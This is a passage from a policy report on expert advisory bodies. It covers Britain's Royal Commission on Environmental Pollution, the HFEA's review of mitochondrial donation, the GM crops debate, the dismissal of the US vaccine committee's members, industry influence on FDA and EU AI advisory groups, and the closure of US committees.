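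Owens distinguishes "direct hits" like the report on lead from reports that slowly changed how officials thought about a problem. Fisher recounts that many of the successes came when a recommendation suited the political mood. Owens considers influence "always contingent", according to *Expert advice and environmental policy*, the University of Oxford's summary of a talk she gave. The Commission did not become reliably more influential with age. Its third report influenced a law within two years, while two much later ones got no answer. Lawton and colleagues put that down to the subjects, since governments find it harder to tell voters to drive and fly less than to tell factories to pollute less.

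In the abstract of her 2012 article, reproduced in *Experts and environmental law* (2013), Owens lists the Commission's endurance over four decades among its strengths, along with its mix of members, its autonomy and its place in networks. All four were present for most of the Commission's life, so this one case can't show how much endurance added.

The Commission's autonomy had limits. A royal warrant made it formally independent, but it needed a cooperative relationship with government to be useful. The WHO staff interviewed by Gopinathan and colleagues thought a fully independent committee needs autonomy from its funders, its members' employers and the institutions it advises. Defra, the environment department, both funded the Commission and received much of its advice.

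In July 2010 the new UK government announced that it would close the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution. In her statement, published by Defra, the environment secretary, Caroline Spelman, paid tribute to the Commission and didn't accuse it of bias or poor work. She argued that few organisations could offer environmental advice in 1970, whereas the government now had many independent sources. The British Ecological Society's *Defra Abolishes Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution* reports that she was also cutting public spending and reforming more than 30 of the department's roughly 90 associated bodies.

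Ministers can therefore trust a body and still think they can manage without it. Spelman's argument had some force, because universities, academies and campaign groups had all built up expertise since 1970. But none of the alternatives she listed had the Commission's job of choosing a neglected problem and studying it across disciplines, with the expectation of a formal government reply. The Commission's reputation among experts also did little to protect it from a budget cut, since most voters wouldn't notice that it had gone.

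### Mitochondrial donation and the fertility regulator

The Commission itself had warned that expert approval wasn't enough. In 1998, after a public outcry over Shell's plan to sink the Brent Spar oil installation at sea, its 21st report called for environmental standards that took more account of people's values. Its chairman said people "must have confidence in the way they are being protected", according to edie's *Royal Commission calls for a new approach to policymaking*.

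Britain's fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), tried to get both kinds of approval for mitochondrial donation, a new form of IVF. Mitochondria supply a cell's energy, and children inherit them from their mothers. Faulty ones can cause severe or fatal disease. To avoid this, doctors move the parents' main genetic material into a donor's egg or embryo with healthy mitochondria. The child then has a small amount of DNA from a third person, which future generations can inherit.

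The UK's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) couldn't license mitochondrial donation unless Parliament voted to change the rules. Health ministers asked the HFEA for advice, and it convened a scientific panel that reported in April 2011, March 2013 and June 2014. The panel found no evidence that the techniques were unsafe, but it listed experiments that researchers should do first. In each later review, it checked what they had done since the last one. Some of the same scientists served throughout, so they could tell whether new results answered their earlier objections.

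In 2012 the HFEA also consulted the public through workshops where people learned about the techniques and discussed them, a survey of a representative sample of nearly 1,000 adults, open meetings, a patient group, and a questionnaire that anyone could fill in. Workshop participants and survey respondents were broadly favourable. More than 1,800 people answered the questionnaire, and most were opposed. The HFEA told ministers that there was general support, and opponents complained that it had played down the questionnaire result.

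The HFEA had reasonable grounds to give the questionnaire less weight, because its respondents were self-selected, like those in the copyright consultation. Opponents were again in the majority in 2014, when about 1,150 of roughly 1,850 responses to a health department consultation opposed the draft rules. But a regulator that runs an open questionnaire and then discounts the answers will probably lose some trust among respondents, even if it is right about the statistics.

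In February 2015 the House of Commons approved the rules allowing mitochondrial donation by 382 votes to 128, and the House of Lords did so by 280 to 48. Members of parliament could vote as they liked. The large majorities suggest that politicians from different parties trusted the scientific advice, although patients' families, medical charities and leading scientists had also campaigned for the change. Many opponents had ethical objections that no safety review could have answered.

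When Parliament voted in 2015, nobody could check whether the panel was right about safety, because no child had been born under the new rules. Politicians had to rely on how the panel worked and on the HFEA's record since 1991 in regulating clinics and embryo research. Doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight births in July 2025. The babies were healthy at birth, though some carried low levels of their mothers' faulty mitochondria, a possibility the panel had discussed.

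That record did not make the HFEA safe either. Ministers announced plans to close it and the Royal Commission in the same month, and dropped the plans for the HFEA only in January 2013. Unlike the Commission, the HFEA had daily work that somebody else would have had to take over, which probably helps to explain why only the HFEA survived.

### The 2003 debate on genetically modified crops

Britain's public debate on genetically modified (GM) crops was a one-off attempt to find out what people thought before ministers decided whether farmers could grow them commercially. The Royal Commission's influential report on genetically engineered organisms came out in 1989, and Parliament passed rules on their release the next year. Neither prevented a fierce public row over GM food in the late 1990s.

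A government advisory commission proposed a public debate on GM crops, and an independent steering board ran it under the name *GM Nation?*. The main part ran from 3 June to 18 July 2003, on a budget of around £500,000. More than 600 meetings took place across the country, and the organisers received about 37,000 questionnaires on paper and online. Just over half of the respondents said they never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain.

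The board knew that the volunteers might not be typical of the public, so it also recruited 77 people who hadn't been active in the controversy. They met in small groups, spent two weeks learning about GM crops, and met again. They began with less fixed opinions than the volunteers, and the board reported that they became more worried as they learned more. The academics who independently evaluated the debate thought the board had read too much into these groups.

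For a better test, the evaluators surveyed 1,363 people chosen to represent the British public. About 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it, and 39% did neither. The survey repeated questions from the debate, and comparing the answers showed that the debate's participants were much more hostile to GM food than the public as a whole. The two groups shared some concerns, particularly about unknown long-term effects. About seven in ten survey respondents had never heard of the debate.

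The 37,000 questionnaires were a poorer guide to public opinion than 1,363 interviews. Most people hadn't heard of the debate, so it was unlikely to make the public trust the decision that followed.

The timing made things worse, because participants were discussing the risks without the evidence that ministers would use. The government had also ordered an economic study, which came out a week before the debate ended, and a scientific review, which came out a few days after. Results from large field trials followed in October. In March 2004 the government rejected a general ban and conditionally approved one type of maize, which its maker, Bayer, withdrew within weeks.

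Self-selected respondents were more hostile than the general public in both the crop debate and the mitochondrial consultation. The two cases differed more in the other evidence available. The HFEA could compare the questionnaire with its own survey, and it returned to the scientific questions when new results arrived. The crop debate ended on a fixed date, before the evidence was complete. But the HFEA also had an easier case to make, because mitochondrial donation offered help to a few families with a terrible disease, while many people thought GM crops would mostly benefit the companies selling them. A standing body might have run the crop debate better and still met the same opposition.

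### The US vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, founded in 1964, recommends vaccines to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a long-standing critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members. He said "a clean sweep" was needed to restore public confidence, Good Morning America reported. He named eight replacements two days later.

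Kennedy also complained that the previous administration had appointed every member, 13 of them in 2024, so President Trump's administration could not have chosen a majority until 2028. An incoming government could reasonably worry about a committee that its opponents had picked. Spreading appointments more evenly would have weakened that complaint, but the complaint didn't justify replacing everyone at once.

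The 17 former ACIP members wrote in *JAMA* that the dismissals had removed valuable institutional knowledge and left the vaccine programme "critically weakened", according to *US vaccine program ‘critically weakened,’ former ACIP members say* in Becker's Hospital Review. They had an obvious interest in saying so, and most had served for less than two years. Much of what people trusted, such as the committee's procedures and specialist working groups, probably predated their appointment.

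On 16 March 2026 federal judge Brian Murphy blocked 13 of Kennedy's appointees. He ruled that Kennedy had broken a law requiring balanced advisory committees and had chosen "distinctly unqualified" people. He also set aside votes by the new committee, including one to weaken the recommendation of hepatitis B vaccine for newborns. The administration appealed only against the block on the appointees. By the time an appeals court heard the case on 6 October, the committee had cancelled two meetings and hadn't met since the ruling (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*). One of the appeal judges doubted that Murphy had explained why he could block the appointees.

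Polls from before and after the dismissals mostly measure trust in the CDC or in federal vaccine advice rather than in the committee. KFF, a health research organisation, has asked adults whether they trust the CDC at least a fair amount for reliable vaccine information. The share who did fell from 63% in September 2023 to 57% in July 2025, according to *New poll* from CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota. It was 47% by early 2026, about the same as in September 2025, according to KFF's *Poll* (2026).

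Two other polls show a similar fall:

- Ipsos and Axios found that trust in federal advice on childhood vaccines dropped from 71% in June 2025 to about 60% in a later poll. Among Democrats it fell from 81% to 66%, and Republicans and independents also became less trusting, according to Scientific American's *Americans’ trust in federal vaccine recommendations declines markedly under Trump*.
- In a Harvard series, trust in the CDC's health recommendations stayed between 74% and 78% from 2022 through 2025 and then fell to about half, PBS reported.

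The dismissals can't explain all of this. CIDRAP's *US poll finds shifting vaccine trust amid health agency overhauls* reports that trust had already begun to fall among Democrats and rise among Republicans by April 2025, two months before the dismissals. In the KFF series, the sharpest drop came between July and September 2025, not straight after the dismissals, and the administration also removed the CDC's director in late August. In January 2026 the CDC cut from 17 to 11 the number of diseases it recommends vaccinating all children against. CIDRAP's *Trust in CDC near pandemic-era low after vaccine schedule changes* reports that trust among Democrats was by then nine points lower than in September.

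In a poll that KFF (2025) published about seven weeks after the dismissals, 40% of the public didn't know enough to say whether Kennedy had changed vaccine policy, so people seem more likely to have reacted to a year of conflict over vaccines than to the membership of one committee. But the polls count against Kennedy's prediction that dismissing the whole committee would restore confidence.

Some people turned to other advisers. About a third of respondents in the Ipsos and Axios poll trusted the American Academy of Pediatrics more than the CDC on childhood vaccines. In one KFF poll, 69% of parents trusted the academy, which the government had removed from the committee's working groups. The academy had its own long record, and parents could keep following its advice without waiting for the federal committee to recover.

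### Does age itself produce trust?

These cases only weakly support the idea that a body gains trust as it ages. The Royal Commission influenced a law within a few years of being set up, and the Warnock Committee earned enough respect in two years to shape a law long after it had closed. The vaccine committee was 61 years old when Kennedy removed all its members, and its age did not protect them or public trust in the agency it advised.

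Survivorship bias also makes the idea hard to test, because governments are more likely to keep a body they trust. Avoiding this bias would require measuring trust in many bodies from their first year onwards, including those that later closed. None of these cases includes such measurements.

The evidence suggests that an advisory body can earn trust by building a record over time, if people can check the results and the body keeps enough of the same staff, members or methods for that record to stay relevant. The record helps most with people who deal with the body repeatedly, such as officials, politicians and specialists. The public usually sees only the government or agency behind the advice.

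A new advisory body can establish a track record sooner if it advises on a fast-moving technology. Predictions about what AI models will do next year can be proved right or wrong within months, whereas the panel on mitochondrial donation waited a decade for its first births. A body that publishes dated predictions and admits its mistakes could build a useful record in two or three years. But its older successes would lose value faster, because being right about one generation of models is limited evidence that it understands the next.

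## How incumbents gain influence over expert advice

Companies with a stake in a technology can influence the advice a government gets about it. They can get sympathetic people appointed to an advisory body, supply its data, pay for its members' research or hire the members afterwards. They can also help choose the questions or submit more evidence than anyone else. Capture is hard to spot because none of this requires a bribe and much of it is ordinary cooperation.

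### Appointments

Twelve of the first 13 outside members of PCAST, the US president's science council, are business people, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin. The other is John Martinis, an academic physicist with a Nobel Prize. President Biden's council had 28 members besides its chairs, 19 of them academic researchers, according to Scientific American's *Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires—and just one scientist*.

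According to the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors*, the council is meant to advise on "strengthening American leadership in science and technology", with a focus on what new technologies mean for American workers. Its chief executives know a lot about the first subject, but they have an obvious interest in the second because some of their companies sell systems that could replace workers. None of the 13 members comes from a trade union. Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, said nearly every member had a direct financial stake in the policies under discussion, as Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *Billionaires, chip makers and one physicist*.

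But Kenny Evans, a science policy specialist at Rice University, told Scientific American that the membership has historically reflected the president's priorities. A president who already agrees with an industry will tend to appoint its leaders, and their advice may have little effect because he would have done the same without it. The order lets Trump name up to 11 more members, which could change the balance.

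The United Nations' scientific panel on AI has a much smaller share of company employees. Four of its 40 members work mainly for large US technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Tony Oweke, who wrote it, used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. He recalls that governments argued about how much influence they should have, but widely agreed that the panel should be independent of big technology companies.

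The panel's founding resolution left open how the panel would settle its rules of procedure. At the climate panel (the IPCC) and its biodiversity counterpart, all member governments meet to decide such rules, including those on conflicts of interest. Four members can't outvote the other 36, but the count of four is based only on members' main jobs and leaves out any research grants or consulting fees the others receive.

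Temporary bodies are probably more exposed to slanted appointments than standing ones. The convenor usually picks everyone at once, and the body ends before anybody can correct the balance of members. Staggered terms give a standing body some protection, because a company would need allies in the appointing office for several years running. The US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology lacks that protection, since each president chooses a new council.

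### Financial ties and votes on US drug committees

To find out whether ties change advice, researchers need to compare many decisions by advisers with and without ties. Outside experts have made thousands of such decisions for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which often asks a committee of them to vote before it decides whether a company can sell a new medicine. Most members serve terms of up to four years, and the FDA adds temporary members for particular meetings.

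*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined the records of 221 meetings that 16 drug committees held between 2001 and 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one voting expert disclosed a financial tie to an affected company, most often consulting work or investments. Standing members disclosed ties at 29% of their appearances, and temporary members at 27%.

This is a rare direct comparison of permanent and temporary advisers, and it shows almost no difference between them. However, the temporary experts were joining permanent committees, and the same agency screened both groups, so the result may not hold for an entirely temporary body.

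At 76 of the meetings, the members voted yes or no on a particular drug. Members with a tie to any affected company were about 10% more likely to vote for the drug than those without one. When Lurie and colleagues excluded the votes of members with ties, the count became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but the majority didn't change sides at any of the 76.

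Lurie and colleagues found that members with ties to a competitor were 20% more likely to support the drug, although approval would presumably hurt the competitor. Members with ties to the drug's own maker showed no significant bias, but only 11 meetings were suitable for that test. The researchers suggested that any tie might indicate a generally favourable attitude to the industry. The FDA replied that members tended to vote against their own financial interests.

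The FDA then paid a consultancy to extend the study to medical devices and biological products and to add meetings up to early 2008. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) found no evidence that having a financial interest tended to make members vote in favour of it. Neither side was neutral, since the FDA funded the second study and Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure.

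*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), a later and larger study, found a clearer pattern in 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. It separated members whose only ties were to the drug's maker from those who also had ties to its competitors.

| Member's ties | Odds of voting for the maker, compared with members without ties | Statistically significant? |
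|---|---|---|
| Only to the drug's maker | 1.49 times | Yes |
| To the maker and its competitors | 1.16 times | No |
| Served on an advisory board only for the maker | 4.97 times | Yes |

On these figures, if a member without ties had a 60% chance of voting for a drug, the chance would be about 69% for a member tied only to its maker and about 88% for one who sat on an advisory board only for that company.

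Pham-Kanter told Relias Media, a medical publisher, that members with many ties may depend less on any one company. They may also have more expertise, or be more sceptical, than members with a single tie. Owning part of the company was another strong predictor of bias. So a rule that only counts ties could exclude a fairly impartial expert with five clients and admit a biased one with a single client.

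Her odds describe individual votes, and a biased vote changes the outcome only if the result is close, as it sometimes has been. In 2005 a committee considered the risks of three COX-2 inhibitor painkillers. Members who had taken consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members' votes, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three off the market. That meeting fell outside the period Lurie and colleagues studied.

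Another committee voted 15 to 11 to keep Bayer's contraceptives Yaz and Yasmin on sale. At least four members had financial ties to Bayer. All four voted with the majority, and without them the vote would have been tied.

These two cases became known because they caused controversy, so they don't show how often ties decide a vote. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand's review of 18 studies, *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, calls the evidence on members' votes mixed. It seems that some ties, especially exclusive ones, bias votes but rarely change what a committee recommends.

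Drug committees also answer unusually clear questions. When they vote on one company's product, it is easy to see who gains, whereas advice on regulating AI affects a whole industry and seldom ends in a recorded vote.

### The EU's expert group on AI

In 2018 the European Commission appointed a temporary group to write ethics guidelines for AI and recommend policies and investments. The Commission had planned for at most 30 members but appointed 52. Of these, 23 came from companies such as Google, IBM and Airbus, and three came from business associations, according to Klöver and Fanta in *No red lines*. They counted only four ethicists, plus ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights.

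The main dispute was about "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, worked on a list of them with Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens on their behaviour, and automatically identifying people by their faces.

Metzinger later said that industry representatives threatened to leave if the word "non-negotiable" stayed in the document. According to EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022), the chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former Nokia executive who sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP, told him to take it out. The final guidelines of April 2019 used the phrase "critical concerns" instead.

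Most of this account comes from Metzinger and from Ursula Pachl of BEUC, a consumer organisation, who both lost the argument. Pachl claimed that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the trade association DigitalEurope, had got the term removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment on the claim but later described the group as very diverse.

Two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, also threatened to leave. They objected to a section by Metzinger and others on long-term risks, such as AI systems that become too intelligent to control, and the group reduced it to a footnote. The group rejected a proposal from Google's representative to copy part of Google's ethics guidelines. The companies benefited from the group's wish for a document everyone would sign, which gave a veto to any member whose departure would embarrass the group.

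Industry's success in removing the term "red lines" also mattered less than it first seemed, because the document was not binding and legislators could still choose stricter rules. The term returned in the group's next report, its policy recommendations, as *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019) notes. Several members complained that the Commission's 2020 policy paper on AI had mostly ignored their detailed proposals, according to Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*. The EU's AI Act later banned some of the uses on Metzinger's list, including social scoring.

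Commissioner Breton (2022) defended the membership in a reply to a member of the European Parliament. He said the final group of 50 had 23 members from industry, 17 from universities and ten from civil society and public bodies. The Commission needed companies of different sizes and from different sectors, he said, because the topics went well beyond ethics. That explains why it wanted several companies, but not why it needed more than twice as many members from industry as from civil society and public bodies combined.

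In *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024) argue from a close reading of the guidelines that they put industry's demands above ethical ones. Like the guidelines, Stamboliev and Christiaens treat ethics and industry as separate camps, although they admit the boundary is fuzzy. Bergmann, who helped draft the red lines, worked for a company, and one of the academics who opposed the section on long-term risks ran a laboratory that Google and Microsoft helped fund.

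Metzinger called the result a compromise he wasn't proud of, but "the best in the world on the subject", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*.

### Company data

An advisory body can depend on a company for information even if none of its members has a financial tie to that company. At FDA meetings, a company seeking approval usually presents its own case, with a team of employees and consultants. The scientists who overestimated Canada's cod stocks relied on the offshore fleet's catch data, which was enough to give them the fleet's view of the fishery even if they didn't favour the fleet.

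An AI developer controls access to its unreleased models. It also knows how it trained them and what went wrong in its internal tests, and it can choose how much of this to share.

A temporary body with a short deadline, like Australia's joint committee on AI, depends more on what companies hand over. A standing body can build up its own data and notice when a company's figures change from one year to the next. But it also has to ask for access again, so it may soften a report to avoid losing next year's data. A temporary body has less reason to do so. These points are inferred, because there are no figures on advisory bodies comparable to the figures on drug committee votes.

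### Research funding

EUobserver found that at least nine of the EU group's academics and civil society members were affiliated with institutions that had funding ties to big technology companies. One of these institutions was Floridi's laboratory at Oxford. Another member, Andrea Renda, held a "Google Chair" at the College of Europe throughout his time in the group. Floridi and Renda both said the money hadn't influenced them, and Renda added that Google had played no part in choosing him.

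Funding can affect advice without changing anyone's mind. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Toronto told EUobserver that academics who are critical of technology companies are less likely to apply for posts those companies fund. If such posts multiply, a government looking for well-known experts will find more who view the companies favourably, even if nobody has told them what to think.

In medicine it can be hard to find a panel without financial ties to industry. *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry* looked at panels that redefined common diseases. On one panel, for a chronic lung disease, three companies that sold drugs for the disease each had ties to 11 of the 12 members.

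Company money also reaches people who are supposed to speak for the public. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied 234 FDA committee meetings held between 2013 and 2022 that included votes. At 38% of the meetings, a patient or consumer representative was actively involved in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At 11%, the group took money from the company whose drug was under review, and the representatives often hadn't disclosed their link to the group. Kanter and Mankowitz didn't test whether these links influenced votes.

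Offices with their own salaried researchers, such as the German parliament's, seem the least exposed to influence through research funding. Part-time experts on both standing and temporary panels usually still run laboratories that need grants. The FDA's permanent and temporary experts have similar rates of conflicts of interest, which suggests that how long a panel lasts matters less here than who pays its members for their other work.

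### Future jobs

An adviser who hopes to work for a company later may avoid offending it now. The FDA's disclosure form covers financial interests that advisers have, have had or are negotiating, but no form can record a job that someone only hopes for.

Rules can also create a market for the services of people who helped to write them, since advisers who recommend audits, licences or training often have the skills to sell them afterwards. In late 2020, after the EU group had finished, Floridi said he was talking to "some major companies" that wanted to make money by auditing AI systems once regulation arrived. Those talks weren't improper, and they don't show that the prospect of such work affected his advice.

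There is little direct evidence on this route. The closest is Pham-Kanter's finding about advisory boards, whose members have a continuing relationship with one company and something to lose if it ends. Full-time staff of a standing office are probably the most exposed, because they build up knowledge that companies will pay for and may have no other job to return to. A professor who spends five months on a temporary panel can go back to teaching. A government can require departing staff to wait a year or two before joining a company they have assessed, but a long wait makes it harder to recruit staff.

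### Control of the agenda

A company can influence a consultation by shaping the question, without having to change anyone's answer. In the UK's consultation on copyright and AI, ministers named their preferred option before anyone had replied. Whoever had persuaded them to prefer it had already influenced the debate, even though ministers later dropped that option.

The order in which an expert group does its work can also favour incumbents. Klöver and Fanta report that the EU expert group suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because it feared the ethics guidelines would be late. The delay suited companies that preferred voluntary rules. Metzinger called this kind of thing "ethics washing", in which companies prolong a debate about principles to put off binding law. The deadline is a simpler explanation for the pause, and the group returned to regulation the next year,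 with Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl jointly responsible for drafting the proposals.

Companies can lobby over a temporary body's mandate only before its work starts, but if they succeed, the members may have no power to broaden it. A standing body that chooses its own topics is better protected. The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, for example, chose to study nanoparticles, a topic that their manufacturers might not have suggested. But a standing body that meets the same companies every month may gradually come to see their problems as the most important ones without noticing the change.

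### Volume of submissions

Anyone can answer an open consultation, but writing a good response takes time, and large companies can pay people to do it. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025, according to *Innovation or irrelevance* by SOMO, a Dutch group that investigates multinationals.

The companies that make a technology don't always send the most responses to a consultation. The British consultations on copyright, GM crops and mitochondrial donation mostly drew critics of the plans or the technology, though some of those critics were also incumbents, such as the creative businesses in the copyright case.

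Speakers at the FDA's public hearings are a better-studied example. Gentilini and colleagues report that speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. Lurie and colleagues found 47 cases in which a company had flown a speaker to a meeting about its own product. Many of these speakers were probably patients who sincerely wanted the drug, but companies were unlikely to fly in patients whom their drug had harmed.

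When the work goes on for years, being able to keep taking part matters more than the number of letters sent. The European committee JTC21 writes technical standards that companies can use to comply with the AI Act. Of its 143 members, 55% represented business, according to a campaign group's count reported in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025), and 9% came from civil society, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025). National committees feed into this work, and a multinational can sit on several at once, while a small charity may struggle to follow even one.

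A call for evidence is more vulnerable than a long-running committee to a sudden flood of responses, because officials must sort through them quickly and have nobody to seek out missing views. A committee is more likely to gradually lose the members who aren't paid for their time.

A consultation with many participants can still give some of them more access than others. Thirteen appointed experts led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and more than 1,000 participants took part. Campaigners accuse the European Commission of giving Google, OpenAI and other large companies privileged access, according to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*.

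### The case for including company experts

Defenders of industry members argue that the people who know a technology best often work for the companies that make it. This is a serious argument, particularly in AI, where the newest models may exist only inside a company for months. Executives can also be scientists. Lisa Su, who runs the chip maker AMD and sits on PCAST, has a doctorate in electrical engineering from MIT. A former member of Biden's council called both her and Martinis outstanding.

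Excluding people with conflicts of interest can leave a committee without expertise it needs. An FDA committee once considered a diabetes drug's risks to the heart without a cardiologist present, partly because its only cardiologist had a conflict. But seven of the 16 committees that Lurie and colleagues studied kept their conflict rates at or below 20%, so committees can often find experts without conflicts if they make the effort.

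The argument also proves less than its supporters sometimes suggest. An engineer at an AI company may know better than anyone how a face recognition system works, but that doesn't make her an authority on whether the police should use it. A panel can also question her without giving her a vote. According to Citeline's *Current, Former US FDA Advisory Committee Members' Reform Idea*, current and former FDA advisers surveyed overwhelmingly favoured letting experts with conflicts of interest join the discussion but not vote.

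That seems a better compromise than excluding company experts or giving them half the seats, though a persuasive witness can still influence many votes. In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner went further and announced that the agency would remove the members who represent industry where the law allowed, even though they had no vote.

### How well the safeguards work

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard, but it doesn't remove the conflict. In 2002 the FDA began asking for more detail about members' ties when a meeting concerned a particular product. Almost everyone complied, yet Lurie and colleagues found little change in how often members had conflicts or stepped aside. The new rules didn't require members to name the competitors they had ties to, and the share who named them fell from 54% to 1%.

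Disclosure helps outsiders only if they can see it. Members of the EU expert group who sat in a personal capacity had to declare their interests, and Breton said the Commission checked the declarations. But the Commission refused to release them, saying they contained personal data. Incomplete records can also mislead an organisation's critics. *Uncovering Big Tech's hidden network*, by Silva, Vranken and Bank, accused participants in EU workshops of hiding their affiliations, but had to be corrected because the documents the Commission had released left out most of that information.

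Recusal, or keeping a member out of a decision, deals with the conflict directly, but the FDA rarely uses it. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) examined 17 meetings of the committees that review opioids and found 15 recusals among 496 invitations, or 3%. The rate could be low because the agency invites few people with conflicts, or because it is lenient with those it invites. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because the FDA withdrew its public guidance on how it judges financial conflicts in 2019 and hadn't replaced it by March 2026.

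Pham-Kanter's results suggest reserving recusal for people who own part of the company or serve only on its advisory board, but she warned that some doctors might then take on extra ties to look less dependent. Stricter recusal would also not affect the FDA's own judgement. When the agency and its advisers disagreed between 2010 and 2021, the agency more often favoured approval, according to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*.

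Rules requiring balanced membership can stop a government from filling an advisory body with people from one side. The US has such a law, which a judge cited in March 2026 when he blocked Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s appointees to the vaccine committee. But officials have to decide which categories to balance. The Commission tried to cover many sectors of business, and industry ended up with nearly half the seats. A rule could instead cap the share of members who would gain or lose money from the advice, including academics whose laboratories depend on the companies.

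A standing body can also recheck its members' independence as their circumstances change. The European Commission can dismiss experts from the scientific panel that supports the AI Act if they no longer meet the independence requirements (European Commission, 2025). This is useful in a field where a professor may join a company halfway through a term, though it also gives the Commission a say over who remains on a panel that advises it.

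The main benefit of public meetings is that outsiders can check what happened. Lurie and colleagues could study the FDA's committees only because the agency published transcripts, while the dispute over the EU group's red lines still rests largely on what members told journalists. Public meetings don't keep companies out, and sponsored speakers can even take advantage of them.

Independent funding reduces the pressure on advisers if it doesn't make them dependent on someone else. A public salary frees researchers from company grants but leaves them reliant on the government they advise. A fixed budget for several years would help with both problems, as would public grants for academics who study AI companies critically. Luke Stark, a Canadian academic who turned down Google's money, told EUobserver that industry funding is nearly impossible to avoid in AI research.

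In-house testing is probably the best way to make advisers less dependent on company data, because it lets them check a company's claims themselves. It suits standing bodies, which can keep the staff and equipment, and a temporary panel could use their results. Governments would still need a legal right to test models before release, since a laboratory that relies on a developer's goodwill for access has reason to avoid publishing results the developer would dislike.

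## How standing bodies are closed, emptied or renewed

In November 1985 the New Jersey legislature created a permanent bioethics commission by law. The 27-member commission helped bring about state laws on determining death and on living wills, but about six years later it had no money. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Biomedical Ethics in U.S. Public Policy* (1993) cites a former staff member who recalled that three of the commission's four legislators had spent much of their time trying to disband it. New York's task force on similar questions had to secure funding each year and was still working in 1993.

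"Standing" means that a body's founders intended it to last. Later governments can decide otherwise, and they often have easier ways to stop its work than closing it.

### How a body ends or stops working

A legislature can usually close a body without repealing the law that created it. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment by ending its funding, and the 1972 act that created it is still in force. Ministers or presidents can end a body that no law requires, as British ministers did with the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution. In February 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that ended several named advisory committees and told officials to find others that were "unnecessary", according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice*.

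A government can also keep a body but stop it from working. Terms on the Environmental Protection Agency's committee on children's health ran out in February 2026. The agency had asked for nominations the previous August and promised to fill the seats by 1 March, but the Union of Concerned Scientists reports that it still hadn't done so months later. The group also reports that the US Preventive Services Task Force, whose advice affects which screening tests insurers must pay for, has not met since March 2025 because four attempts to meet were blocked.

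Repealing the law that created a committee takes a public vote, but few people notice when a seat goes unfilled or a meeting is cancelled. Counts of closed committees can therefore understate how much advice a government has stopped receiving. They can also overstate it, because agencies sometimes merge several committees into one.

### Counting the US closures

Several organisations have counted the committees that the US government closed in 2025, but their totals cover different parts of the government. Bloomberg Law found about 160 across the whole government. The Union of Concerned Scientists found 150 at science agencies alone, according to Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers*. The journal *Nature* found 77 at the health department, in an analysis that Scientific American republished as *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*. Abrams (2026), in *Trump 2.0’s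 Health Policy Playbook*, counted 75 at the same department for the consumer group Public Citizen.

| Who counted | Committees closed | Where | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Law | About 160 | All federal agencies | October 2024 to September 2025 |
| Union of Concerned Scientists | 150 | Science agencies | 2025 |
| *Nature*, in Scientific American | 77 | Health department | 2025 |
| Abrams | 75 | Health department | 2025 |

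The counts overlap, so adding them would count many committees two or three times. The health department accounts for nearly half of Bloomberg Law's total, which is consistent with both figures for that department.

Differences in period and method may explain why the Union of Concerned Scientists' figure of 150 for science committees is so close to Bloomberg Law's 160 for all federal committees, many of which advise on other subjects. Bloomberg Law's year ended in September 2025, so its count includes six closures from President Biden's last months in office and misses any from the final quarter of 2025, which the Union could count. The Union also classifies committees by their agency's mission rather than by their own subject. Its figure is probably the hardest to check, because it made its own count after finding that the official list of closures stopped at 2024.

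The US government routinely closes advisory committees. It has ended an average of 39 a year and created 47 since records began in 1997. In the year to September 2025 it ended about four times the usual number, and the Trump administration had created only six by that autumn. Bloomberg Law calls this by far the biggest purge on record, but those records don't cover 1993, when President Clinton ordered agencies to end at least a third of the committees that no law required. In his first term, Trump called for a cut of the same size and tried to cap the total at 350, according to AIP, a federation of physics societies.

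### Fewer meetings and more hand-picked groups

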